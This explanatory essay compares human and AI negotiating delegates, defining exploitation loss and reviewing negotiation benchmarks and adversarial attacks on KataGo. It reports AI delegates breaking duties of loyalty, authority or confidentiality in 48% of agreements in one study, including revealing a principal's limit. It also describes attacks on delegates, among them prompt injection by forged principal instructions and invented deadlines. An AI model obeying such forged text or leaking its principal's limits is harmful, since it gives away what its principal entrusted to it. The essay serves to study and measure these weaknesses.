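# Human diplomats and AI agents as negotiating delegates: which is easier to exploit, and by what standard?

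## What is a negotiating delegate, and what counts as exploiting one?

A negotiating delegate is a person or an AI system that negotiates on behalf of someone else. Diplomats negotiate for states, estate agents for people selling a house, and lawyers for clients who want to settle. Companies have also begun to hand some of this work to large language models, AI systems that read and write text. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, cite Walmart, which uses AI agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate minor purchases with thousands of suppliers.

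The principal is the person, group or state that the delegate negotiates for. The counterparty is the other side, or whoever negotiates for it. A principal who uses a delegate saves time and may get a more skilled negotiator, but the delegate then holds the principal's private information and can commit the principal to a deal.

A delegate's mandate is what it may agree to. Part of a diplomat's mandate is set out in a legal document, which the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) calls "full powers". In it, a state's competent authority names the person who may negotiate a text, adopt it or consent to it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need the document, because their office carries the authority. Full powers only show the other side that the delegate can sign. Private instructions set out how far the delegate should give way,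 and the other side would gain a lot from reading them.

The most valuable information in the instructions is usually the reservation point, the worst deal that is still no worse for the principal than walking away. It depends on what the principal could get elsewhere. Suppose a seller would rather keep an item than sell it for less than 100, and a buyer would rather go without than pay more than 200. Any price in between leaves both better off. The surplus is the two sides' combined gain over walking away, here 100, and each side's part of it is its share. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests built on business-school exercises, gives the general form. If a deal is worth $u_i$ to side $i$ and walking away is worth $b_i$, then side $i$ gains $u_i - b_i$, the surplus is the sum of the two gains, and a side's share is its own gain divided by that sum.

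When price is the only issue, the surplus stays at 100 whatever the two sides agree on, so they are only dividing it. When there are several issues, such as the salary, start date and location in a job offer, the two sides may rank them differently, and they can then increase the surplus by trading concessions. A delegate can therefore fail its principal by claiming too little of the surplus or by missing a deal that would have enlarged it.

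### How a language model negotiates

Before the talks start, somebody writes the model a prompt describing its role, what the possible terms are worth to its principal, and what happens if there is no deal. Liang and Xu treat this prompt as the mandate. In the protocol of Zhu and colleagues, each side sees only its own instructions, and the two exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. They reach a deal if one side proposes definite terms and the other accepts them. Otherwise, each side gets its walk-away value.

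*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests models in situations closer to everyday delegation, involving refunds, medical bills, deposits and second-hand sales. On each turn the model writes a message and picks one action from a fixed list: propose, accept, reject, share a document, ask the principal, escalate the complaint or end the talks. The mandate has two thresholds. The model may accept on its own above the higher one, must never accept below the lower one, and must ask the principal before accepting anything in between. In 30% of the situations the principal raises the lower threshold halfway through, as real principals do.

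Only the action binds the principal, but the message can be just as expensive. If a model's message includes its principal's limit, the model has given money away without agreeing to anything.

A model can also agree to a plainly bad deal without being tricked, so a terrible deal is not in itself evidence that anyone exploited the delegate. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which one language model sold to another, with the buyer holding private information about demand. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, against 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, models respected the walk-away value in 95% to 100% of cases, but this was a favourable sample because the researchers had first screened out models that couldn't reliably walk away when no acceptable deal existed. Nobody in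 either study had set out to trick the models into losing money.

### Exploitation loss

Exploitation loss is what the principal loses because the counterparty manipulated, corrupted or deceived the delegate, compared with the same negotiation without that conduct. In the earlier sale example, the seller's floor is 100 and the buyer's ceiling is 200. If the seller's delegate would get 150 from a buyer who didn't manipulate it but gets 130 from one who does, the exploitation loss is 20, a fifth of the surplus. The seller still gains 30 over walking away and might well be pleased with the sale.

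Suppose instead that the manipulation drives the price down to 90. The exploitation loss is now 60, and the seller would have been better off with no deal, because the price is 10 below the floor. If the manipulation misfires and the talks collapse, the seller loses the whole 50 that a plain negotiation would have brought. The buyer gains what the seller loses at 130 and at 90, but nobody gains the 50 lost in the collapse.

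One negotiation is a noisy thing, so in practice the comparison has to be between averages. If $v$ is the value of the outcome to the principal,

$$\text{exploitation loss} = E[v \mid \text{plain counterparty}] - E[v \mid \text{manipulative counterparty}],$$

with the delegate, the mandate and the case the same on both sides. Exploitability is then how large a loss a determined counterparty can cause. That makes it a worst case: a delegate that withstands nine tricks and falls badly for the tenth is highly exploitable, whatever its average. And because the baseline is the delegate's own result in a plain negotiation, the measure leaves open whether 150 was a good price to begin with, by the standard of an ideal bargainer or of an ordinary human one.

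Many poor outcomes involve no exploitation. A patient buyer with a good alternative and a firm opening offer may get the item for 130 by fair means, and then the exploitation loss is zero. When Liang and Xu replaced a buyer running on GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini and left the seller unchanged, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 37.9% to 35.2% because the seller outplayed a weaker opponent. Poor instructions from the principal can do more damage than a weaker model, and that loss isn't exploitation by the other side either. The prompts' instructions about how patient to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu's design could explain.

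Liu's test shows one way to measure the loss properly. It runs each situation once with a cooperative counterparty and again with several tactics. Four of these tactics keep the cooperative counterparty's schedule of concessions and change only the language, so any difference from the cooperative run comes from the words. Another tactic, a low opening offer with slow concessions, is ordinary hard bargaining. Stonewalling mixes hard bargaining with a change in language, because the counterparty concedes nothing and an institution also falsely claims that the customer has nowhere to escalate.

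In the same test, a simple rule-following agent that Liu wrote as a reference captured on average 0.70 of the surplus open to a faithful delegate. When Liu added one line in which the agent stated its principal's limit, the figure fell to 0.00, with every agreement landing exactly on the limit. For two language models, the added line lowered the figure by 0.30 and 0.32, counting only cases where both runs ended in a deal and the model hadn't already revealed the limit. These are high estimates, because Liu programmed the counterparty to offer exactly the disclosed limit and hold there, while today's language models often fail to use such information. The loss counts as exploitation loss if the counterparty used a pretext to get the limit. If the delegate disclosed it unprompted, the fault lies with the delegate, because the counterparty only bargained sensibly with what it heard.

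Bluffing makes it harder to say what counts as exploitation. A buyer who can pay up to 200 but says "I can't go above 140" is technically deceiving the seller, but experienced negotiators expect such bluffs and discount them. It seems best to treat them as part of the plain negotiation and to count as exploitation what goes beyond them: invented facts, forged documents, side payments and fake instructions. A stricter standard of honest bargaining would raise the baseline and so the measured loss, though the effect may be modest. Zhu and colleagues found that models that lied more than their opponents took about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus for each standard deviation of extra lying. This is a correlation, and language models judged what counted as a lie.

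*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, uses "policy exploitation" to mean that an agent identifies a flaw in the counterparty's agent and builds a strategy around it. This can produce borderline cases even when nobody lies. Suppose the seller's delegate always asks 200 and then meets the buyer halfway. A buyer who opens at 100 pays 150, while a buyer who has noticed the habit opens at 60 and pays 130. It seems fair to call the delegate "manipulated", and to count the missing 20 as an exploitation loss, if the buyer went looking for the defect and the move would earn nothing against a delegate without it, but not if the buyer merely opened low and got lucky. The two cases may look identical in the transcript.

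### Loyalty, judgement and authority

A counterparty can bring the price down from 150 to 130 in quite different ways.

Exploitation can target the delegate's loyalty. The buyer privately offers the seller's delegate 5 to settle at 130. The delegate knows that 150 was within reach but takes the money and settles. The seller loses 20, and the buyer gains 15 after paying the bribe. Personal threats against the delegate are also attacks on loyalty, since a frightened delegate has stopped working for the principal.

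The buyer can distort the delegate's judgement by inventing a report of falling prices, flattering the delegate, or announcing a deadline that doesn't exist. The delegate is still trying to do its best for the seller and believes that 130 is a good price.

An exploit can also target authority, meaning the delegate's sense of whose orders it follows. Suppose the buyer forges an instruction from the seller to accept 130. The delegate may be perfectly loyal, and may even think the price too low, but it obeys. With AI delegates, this usually takes the form of prompt injection, in which an AI system treats an outsider's text as an instruction from its principal.

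The seller loses the same 20 each time, but each attack needs a different protection. Better pay and vetting might stop the bribe but wouldn't stop the forged message. A reliable way to check who sent an instruction stops the forged message but leaves the delegate just as gullible about market reports. Some tricks are also easy to misclassify. In one of Liu's tactics, the counterparty invents a legal or policy cap on what it can pay. Although the cap sounds like an appeal to authority, this is an attack on judgement, because the delegate is given a false claim about the world rather than an order.

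Lawyers have long drawn similar lines. The United Nations convention on treaties, in its part on invalid treaties, has separate articles on fraud and on the corruption and coercion of a state's representative, but does not list a poor bargain as a ground for invalidity. The fraud article, reprinted by AALCO, a legal consultative organisation of Asian and African states, lets a state invoke another negotiating state's fraudulent conduct as invalidating its consent if that conduct induced it to conclude the treaty. Corruption and coercion match the loyalty route, and fraud matches judgement. Authority fits less neatly, because the articles on authority concern delegates who act without authorisation or beyond a restriction on it, whereas a delegate who obeys a forged order believes it is authorised.

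Agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, sets out duties that a delegate owes its principal. Liu takes five of them (loyalty, obedience to actual authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence) and checks each against the record of the talks. Liu uses "loyalty" in a narrower sense, counting any deal worse than the principal's limit as a breach, whatever caused it. Across 17 freely downloadable models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one of the duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful overall, so the deal rate helps to rank them, but closing a particular deal doesn't prove that a delegate kept its duties.

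### Why rival groups would want to bargain at all

Much more is at stake than in the sale at 150 when groups with opposed values trade concessions over arrangements meant to last a very long time. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that such groups often have something to trade, though this isn't obvious. He defines moral trade as trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat because it is convenient. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they see as a large moral gain.

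Even direct opponents can make a deal that both prefer. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, and both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they agree to send the money there.

The terms from the sale also apply here. The default is what the two would do without an agreement, and neither will accept anything worse than the default by their own moral view. Ord calls the gain above it "moral surplus" and notes that a considerable part of it may go to waste, depending on how the parties negotiate. Moral trade also has a weakness that ordinary sales mostly lack, because Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and he thinks contract law can't supply it. A delegate who believes a false story about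 what the other side would otherwise have done gives something up in return for a concession that requires no sacrifice from the other side. Ord adds that the trade is better according to the moral views of the people who make it, but outsiders may find it worse.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill extend the argument to the far future in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that AI far beyond human ability could make contracts iron-clad, and that huge numbers of "superintelligence delegates" could search for such deals. They are less hopeful when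 both sides want ever more of the same resources and each has a very particular use for them, because the two sides then have little to trade.

If bargains over galaxies ever happen, delegates will presumably make them, and losing a fifth of the surplus would be an enormous loss, perhaps with no later round in which to win it back. Existing experiments concern refunds, salaries and supply contracts, so any conclusion about galaxies is a long extrapolation.

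The Forethought essay identifies threats as the most worrying danger, but these need not involve exploiting a delegate. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays. Even a few threats carried out could wipe out much of the value that trade had created. Alice hasn't deceived or bribed anyone's delegate. Bob's delegate may report the threat accurately and Bob may decide to pay, so his loss, however large, is not an exploitation loss by the definition above. The law of treaties similarly has separate articles for coercion of a state's representative and coercion of the state itself.

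## Should an AI delegate be judged against an ideal or against people?

Exploitation loss compares a delegate only with its own result in a plain negotiation. A principal deciding whether to appoint the delegate also needs an outside standard, and the choice of standard can settle the decision before any testing. A delegate that secures 80% of what was available falls well short of a perfect bargainer but quite possibly does better than most people.

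### Four standards

The strictest standard comes from theory. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, built a trading game that shows what it involves. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value, somewhere between $0.10 and $1.00, for each other colour. The players take turns proposing swaps. The researchers then calculate the best possible final allocation, the one that maximises

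$$\sum_i \sum_g v_{ig}\, a_{ig},$$

where $v_{ig}$ is what a chip of colour $g$ is worth to player $i$, and $a_{ig}$ is how many of those chips the player ends up with. Trading can't create or destroy chips, and no player may finish worse off than at the start.

People, language models and a program written for the game all averaged at most 80% of this maximum. Qian and colleagues think players are unlikely to reach it, because the calculation uses everyone's private values at once and real players have reason to hide theirs. Someone who values blue chips at $0.90 may do better by acting as if they were worth $0.60, and when everyone does this, some worthwhile swaps never happen. No bargaining procedure can guarantee both that players realise every possible gain and that they do best by being honest.

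The maximum also measures the total gain, but a principal cares about its own share. In the earlier sale, where the seller's floor was 100 and the buyer's ceiling was 200, a delegate who sold at 100 would fully meet the standard and gain nothing for the seller.

Another theoretical benchmark is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no side can do better by changing only its own. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* uses it to test language models in auctions and similar games. The benchmark works best when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down one final price, and the sale goes ahead only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If the buyer writes 130, the seller's best reply is 130, and if the buyer writes 150, the best reply is 150. Every price from 100 to 200 is an equilibrium, so the benchmark can't be used to judge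 whether 130 was a poor result for the seller. If delegates had to meet either theoretical benchmark, practically no human or AI that a principal could appoint would qualify.

A much lower standard is the average person. The people in the trading game were 216 Americans recruited online with no entry requirements. In the middle version of the game, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 62% of the maximum and the people reached 59%, so the model meets this standard. That may be all a tenant needs to know before letting a model argue over a deposit, since the tenant would otherwise do the arguing. The comparison is of very little use to a government, because governments send diplomats to negotiate treaties.

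A principal who would otherwise hire a lawyer or an estate agent should compare the AI with a trained professional. A model that negotiates only as well as the general public would fail that comparison. A model that judges the other side's priorities well and trades concessions skilfully might pass if nobody had tested it with forged messages, even if it would follow a forged instruction to sign anything.

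The remaining standard is a professional diplomat with staff, instructions and superiors. If an ambassador misjudges an offer, an adviser may spot the mistake or a minister may refuse the text. Under the United Nations convention on treaties, adopting a text and consenting to be bound by it are separate acts, which leaves time for somebody at home to object. By this standard, a principal would reject a brilliant AI bargainer that could bind the principal on its own, but might accept a mediocre one that had to refer doubtful offers back. The models in Liu's tests must do this when an offer falls between their two thresholds. It would be unfair to compare a model without any checks to a whole foreign ministry, so the AI should be tested with checks of its own.

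For lasting agreements between groups, this last standard seems the right one, because the AI would replace a delegation that has superiors. It is also the hardest to measure, since nobody can put a foreign ministry through the same negotiation two hundred times.

### The case for comparing with people

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticised policy economists for concluding that an existing arrangement was inefficient only because it fell short of an ideal. He called this the "nirvana approach" and recommended comparing arrangements that could really exist. *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints the central passage.

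Demsetz named three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages, and versions of all three appear in arguments about AI delegates. Somebody commits the "grass is always greener" fallacy by showing that a model gives way to an invented deadline and concluding that a person should do the job, without testing people with the same deadline. Demanding a delegate that never believes a false claim is the "free lunch" fallacy, because such a delegate would have to check or disbelieve everything and would lose good deals through delay and suspicion. Somebody who defends human delegates by imagining ones who never tire and never take money commits the "people could be different" fallacy.

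Ideals are still useful for comparison. Demsetz allowed the comparative analyst to measure against an ideal, so long as every practical alternative is measured against it too. The calculated maximum in the trading game can be used this way. It would be silly to reject a delegate for falling short of that maximum, but we can use it to compare people, models and the purpose-built program on one scale.

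Demsetz's method is hard to follow in practice. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) argues that Demsetz himself had taken the nirvana approach two years before he criticised it, in a famous paper on property rights that analysed a single institution while claiming to compare several. A writer comparing delegates can easily make the same mistake by setting a model's documented blunders against an imagined diplomat and calling that a human baseline.

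The best-known calculation of the harm that waiting for perfection could do is about driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared 500 possible futures for American roads. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They improve with the miles they drive until, by 2035, they are about 90% safer than human drivers were at the time of the study. They save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect, the estimate falls to 580,000. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 futures.

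Kalra thought regulators should probably hold cars to a higher standard than the average driver, though short of near-perfection, because a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a company that develops autonomous vehicles, and states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

The basic point applies to negotiation too. If an AI delegate is better than the person it replaces, the principal loses something every year they wait for a perfect one. The parts of the model that make early adoption so attractive apply less well. Cars improve with use partly because crashes are obvious, but a seller who got 130 may never find out that they could have got 150. Failures on the road are also averaged over millions of journeys, while a permanent agreement may be negotiated only once. And unlike bad weather,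 a counterparty can study the software to find out what makes it fail.

### The case against, and how a baseline goes wrong

Outperforming a human delegate is a weak recommendation for an AI if the human was also unfit for the job. Suppose two groups are about to divide something permanently, and experience suggests that human delegates in such talks often lose a third of their principal's gain to a skilled manipulator. An AI that loses a quarter is better, but it may be sensible to give neither the power to sign.

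That conclusion can be drawn only if the principal has other options, and it often does. It can negotiate in person, announce a fixed price, hold a sealed-bid auction or leave things as they are for another year. Demsetz's approach, applied consistently, includes these among the alternatives. Comparing only an AI delegate with a human one leaves out the option of having no delegate, which may well be best when the current situation is tolerable and the deal is irreversible.

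Judging an AI delegate against people can also excuse a flaw that would be easy to fix. Suppose a purchasing model obeys any email that bears its principal's name. Checking the sender's identity might remove much of the problem, and the developer can't justify omitting that check by pointing out that junior staff fall for forged emails too. For a fixable flaw, the relevant comparison is between the model with and without the fix, after accounting for the fix's expense and drawbacks.

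Judging an AI delegate against people also requires a good comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems on chemical and biological tasks, lists what readers need to know about a human baseline. The developer should say how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It should also describe the conditions and resources they had, report any differences from the AI's test, and justify its choice of human score unless that score is the mean or the same measure used for the model. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why.

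Each item corresponds to a way that a comparison of negotiators can mislead. Five volunteers are too few to separate skill from luck. A model will look better against students with nothing at stake than against working lawyers. A person with ten minutes and no calculator is a poor comparison for a model that can compute the value of every package. If a developer compares the model's best result in ten attempts with the average person's single attempt, the difference reflects the extra attempts as well as skill.

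Developers have often left such details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. It found that developers included many of the details inconsistently and that a few appeared in none of the reports. Those tests concern chemistry and biology, and reporting in negotiation studies may be more or less complete.

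Qian and colleagues report their human sample well. They paid each participant a $4 base payment plus the gains from one of two games, and gave the models the same starting chips and information. Even so, their baseline supports only a limited comparison. The participants weren't professionals, and people played only with people while models played only with copies of the same model. People and GPT-4o also reached similar totals in different ways. People's proposals were rejected more often, while GPT-4o made more conservative proposals that were usually accepted. A player that makes conservative offers to friendly copies of itself might do much worse against someone who has learned to wait for such offers.

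### Why average results do not measure exploitability

A delegate's average result depends on which opponents the tester includes. If 99 of 100 bargain plainly and the other uses a trick that leads the delegate into a disastrous deal, the average will still look excellent. Exploitability measures the delegate's worst case, so a delegate can improve its average without becoming less exploitable.

The board game Go is the clearest demonstration of this. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one, and later programs became much stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. KataGo had learned by playing itself, which might be expected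 to find and fix its weaknesses.

The researchers trained a rival program, called an adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how KataGo's neural network evaluated any position, but not the network's internal settings. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead, after training with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick with a hard rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captured it. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million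 positions before each move.

The adversary could beat KataGo, which could beat professionals, but it was so bad at Go that an ordinary club player could beat it. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training from December 2022, and the new versions held up well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this and two other defences would work against attackers who adapted to them. Further training of the adversary raised its win rate against the repaired KataGo from 0% to 92%. Another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also found a new kind of trap in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two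 stones for no reason.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at the same deep search setting. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. So this defence made attacks harder, at least for some attackers. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and a retrained adversary beat that program in 78% of games.

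*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) later reported a better result: a network that mixes two designs cut an adversary program's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The reduction is large, but an attack that works almost a quarter of the time is still a serious weakness. The lesson from Tseng and colleagues is that a defence has to be tested against adversaries that have trained against it.

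KataGo is still stronger than people in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He won the deciding game with calm territorial play. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). The match is therefore weak evidence about whether the ring trick still works. The latest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and their results don't establish how a 2026 version would do against a newly trained adversary.

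The human baseline can be harder to meet than critics often assume. For average play in Go it is a very low bar, since people would lose almost every ordinary game to KataGo. But one of the robustness tests that Tseng and colleagues propose is whether an opponent can make the program commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit, and none of their defended programs passed.

The attacks on KataGo show that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose almost every time to a tailored attack that takes relatively little compute. They can't be used to estimate how exploitable an AI negotiator is, because defence is easier in Go in some ways and harder in others. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, while a counterparty in a negotiation can write anything. But the attackers could practise against a copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, and a principal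 may be able to deny a counterparty that kind of access. A blunder in Go also loses the whole game, whereas a firm price floor limits the damage that a foolish delegate can do.

It also shows why a clean test record is weak evidence that a delegate is hard to exploit. In game theory, exploitability is how much the best possible opponent can gain beyond what it would get if both sides played perfectly. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers can calculate this exactly only in small games, and Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Any attack that somebody finds therefore gives only a lower bound on the true weakness. If ten tricks fail against an AI delegate, an eleventh may still work. The same is true of a human delegate, and testers have usually searched for human weaknesses less aggressively and with less computing power.

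### How often would an attack have to happen?

Suppose a principal has to choose between a human and an AI delegate, and measures both against the result a faultless delegate would have secured. In this invented example, the human loses 12% of the surplus on average. The AI loses 8% in a normal negotiation and 60% when the counterparty uses an attack designed for it.

If a fraction $p$ of negotiations involve the attack, the AI's average loss is

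$$8(1-p) + 60p = 8 + 52p$$

per cent. This is below the human's 12% only when $52p < 4$, so $p$ must be less than $1/13$. The AI is better if fewer than about 1 negotiation in 13 is attacked. Over 100 negotiations with a surplus of 100 each, five attacks would leave the AI with a total loss of 1,060 against the human's 1,200. With ten attacks, the AI would lose 1,320.

An ordinary benchmark, in which nobody attacks, would show 8% against 12% in the AI's favor. Choosing the AI would then be right for a firm that negotiates thousands of small contracts with suppliers who have neither the skill nor the motive to look for the flaw, but it could be badly wrong elsewhere.

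The calculation assumes that the human's loss stays at 12% however many counterparties turn hostile. This favors the human, because people who can design an attack on a model can presumably also design one for a person. If a tailored attack made the human lose 30%, the AI would be better as long as fewer than about 12% of negotiations were attacked. If the human lost 60% too, the AI would never be worse. So the answer depends on the human's loss under attack, which a baseline from friendly negotiations doesn't measure.

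Which weakness the developer works on also matters. Halving the AI's normal loss, from 8% to 4%, would move the break-even point from 1 negotiation in 13 to 1 in 7. Cutting the loss under attack from 60% to 20% would instead move it to 1 in 3. A developer who looks only at average scores in friendly tests would see only the first improvement.

$p$ can change, unlike the share of rainy days for a car, which is more or less fixed, because counterparties choose whether to attack. They have more reason to do so when an attack earns more. In the example, a successful attack moves 52% of the surplus away from the principal. If most of that goes to the counterparty, an attack that costs as much to develop as the entire surplus of one negotiation pays for itself after two or three uses. An attack rate measured before the flaw became known would then be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

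In a single negotiation with very high stakes, the counterparty might spend years looking for an attack, so it would be prudent to set $p$ close to 1. The AI's 8% then hardly matters. The principal would want to compare the 60% with what its human delegation, including advisers and superiors, would lose to an equally well-prepared opponent.

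## How do people and language models compare in the same negotiation?

Most experiments with people and language models test ordinary bargaining, in which nobody tries to corrupt or trick the other side's delegate. They help estimate normal losses, like the 8% and 12% in the example above, but not losses under attack. Still, a model that bargains badly with honest opponents would make a poor delegate no matter how well it resisted tricks.

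The meaning of a comparison between people and models depends on who negotiated with whom. In a head-to-head experiment, a person negotiates with a model, so the result shows how each copes with the other. In a matched experiment, people negotiate with people and models with models, and the researchers compare the two groups on the same case. A model can look good in a matched experiment because its opponent is a copy with the same habits.

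### Business students and GPT-5

For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues had students at an American business school negotiate with GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. The students were at the end of a negotiation course. They received course credit and individual feedback for taking part, and could win money in a lottery.

In the price case, students played the seller of a small property and GPT-5 played the buyer, and they could negotiate only the price. The main analysis covers 68 sessions, balanced so that each side spoke first equally often. In half of them, GPT-5 had a planning aid, which is extra software that makes the model track what the other side seems to want and set goals for each round. On average, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%, which would mean a price of just under 140 in the earlier example of a sale. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students even without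 the aid.

This looks like a clear win for the model, but the student was always the seller, and no students negotiated the case with each other. Some roles are simply easier. In a similar price case that Zhu and colleagues gave only to models, they estimated the advantage of one role over the other at 0.470 on a log-odds scale. Leaving aside who speaks first, two equally skilled models would then split the surplus so that the favoured role gets

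$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.470}} \approx 0.615,$$

or 61.5%. The property case may be better balanced, and GPT-5 may well have earned its share through skill. But an advantage of that size for the buyer could account for the whole gap. Swapping the roles in half the sessions would have separated the two explanations.

In the other head-to-head case, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated salary, bonuses, start date, location and other terms. This time GPT-5 played each role equally often, always with the planning aid. The students took the case home as their final assignment, just after being coached on how to trade concessions. In the 40 sessions analysed, GPT-5 took 46.2% of the surplus and the students 53.8%. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), but 40 sessions are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side.

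When a negotiation covers several issues, the principal cares about the size of the surplus as well as the delegate's share of it. A delegate that gets 46% of a surplus of 100 earns more for its principal than one that gets 54% of a surplus of 80. Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the surplus in a matched experiment with a different job-offer case. Twenty-three pairs of students negotiated, and each model negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times. Each pair's score was the surplus it created divided by the largest possible surplus.

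| Negotiators | Score, plain | Deals | Score, with planning aid | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 0.874 | 23 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 19 of 20 | 0.970 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 20 of 20 | 0.948 | 18 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 19 of 20 | 0.941 | 18 of 20 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 19 of 20 | 0.962 | 15 of 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 18 of 20 | 0.895 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 19 of 20 | 0.903 | 20 of 20 |
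| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 20 of 20 | 0.860 | 12 of 20 |

Without the aid, three of the 13 models tested scored significantly higher than the students and six scored significantly lower. With the aid, five scored higher and none scored lower. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the aid mainly helps weaker models avoid poor results.

The aid helps less than the scores suggest, because they cover only negotiations that ended in a deal the researchers could verify. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.754 to 0.860 with the aid, but its verified deals fell from 20 to 12. Counting the missing deals as zero surplus lowers its average to 0.516, and lowers Grok 3's from 0.811 to 0.722. Some of the missing deals may only be badly formatted final answers, which are easier to fix than bad judgement. After the same correction, GPT-5 still scores higher than the students with or without the aid (0.912 without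 it).

The 13 models were also a selected group. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept those that passed several checks, including completing this same job-offer case. A principal who picked a model at random would probably get a worse one.

### Similar totals, different conduct

Qian and colleagues built a new three-player trading game, so it could not have been in any model's training data. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in all three versions of the game, between 54% and 69% of the calculated maximum. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's model from the same period, reached only 42% to 45%. A program written for the game did best, with 74% to 80%.

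That program is a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to unknown facts and updates them on evidence. It starts with every combination of private values that the other players might have. For each possible offer, it multiplies its own gain by the chance that somebody will accept, and it proposes the offer with the highest result. It then discards the values that don't fit the response. For example, if a player could trade three blue chips for four green ones, worth $2.00 in total, but refuses, the program keeps only values of about $0.67 or more for each of that player's blue chips.

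The program asked for more chips than it offered, and the other players, all copies of it, often refused. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, as though equal numbers were fair, even though they valued the colours differently. They did this while playing with anonymous strangers, when they had little reason to protect a reputation. The language models tended to offer more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and their proposals more often left them worse off. GPT-4o also tended to commit chips early and then lack the ones it needed for a better trade later.

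Such generosity may work only among copies of the same model. Qian and colleagues warn that harder bargainers might exploit it, but people, language models and the program never played each other, so this remains a guess. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from May 2024, so their behavior may not carry over to newer models.

The prompts and software around a model can matter as much as the model. Qian and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Flash too, but dropped it because it couldn't reliably propose valid trades. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, gave the same model more supporting prompts for the same game, and it outperformed people when models filled all three seats. (Kehang Zhu led this study and Chris Zhu led PieArena.)

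*Choose Your Agent* then tested what happens when people can use such a model. In groups of three, 243 participants each played three games, with the same model in a different role each time. As an adviser it suggested trades, as a coach it commented on the player's own proposals, and as a delegate it could act for the player. On every turn, participants could ignore the AI and decide for themselves.

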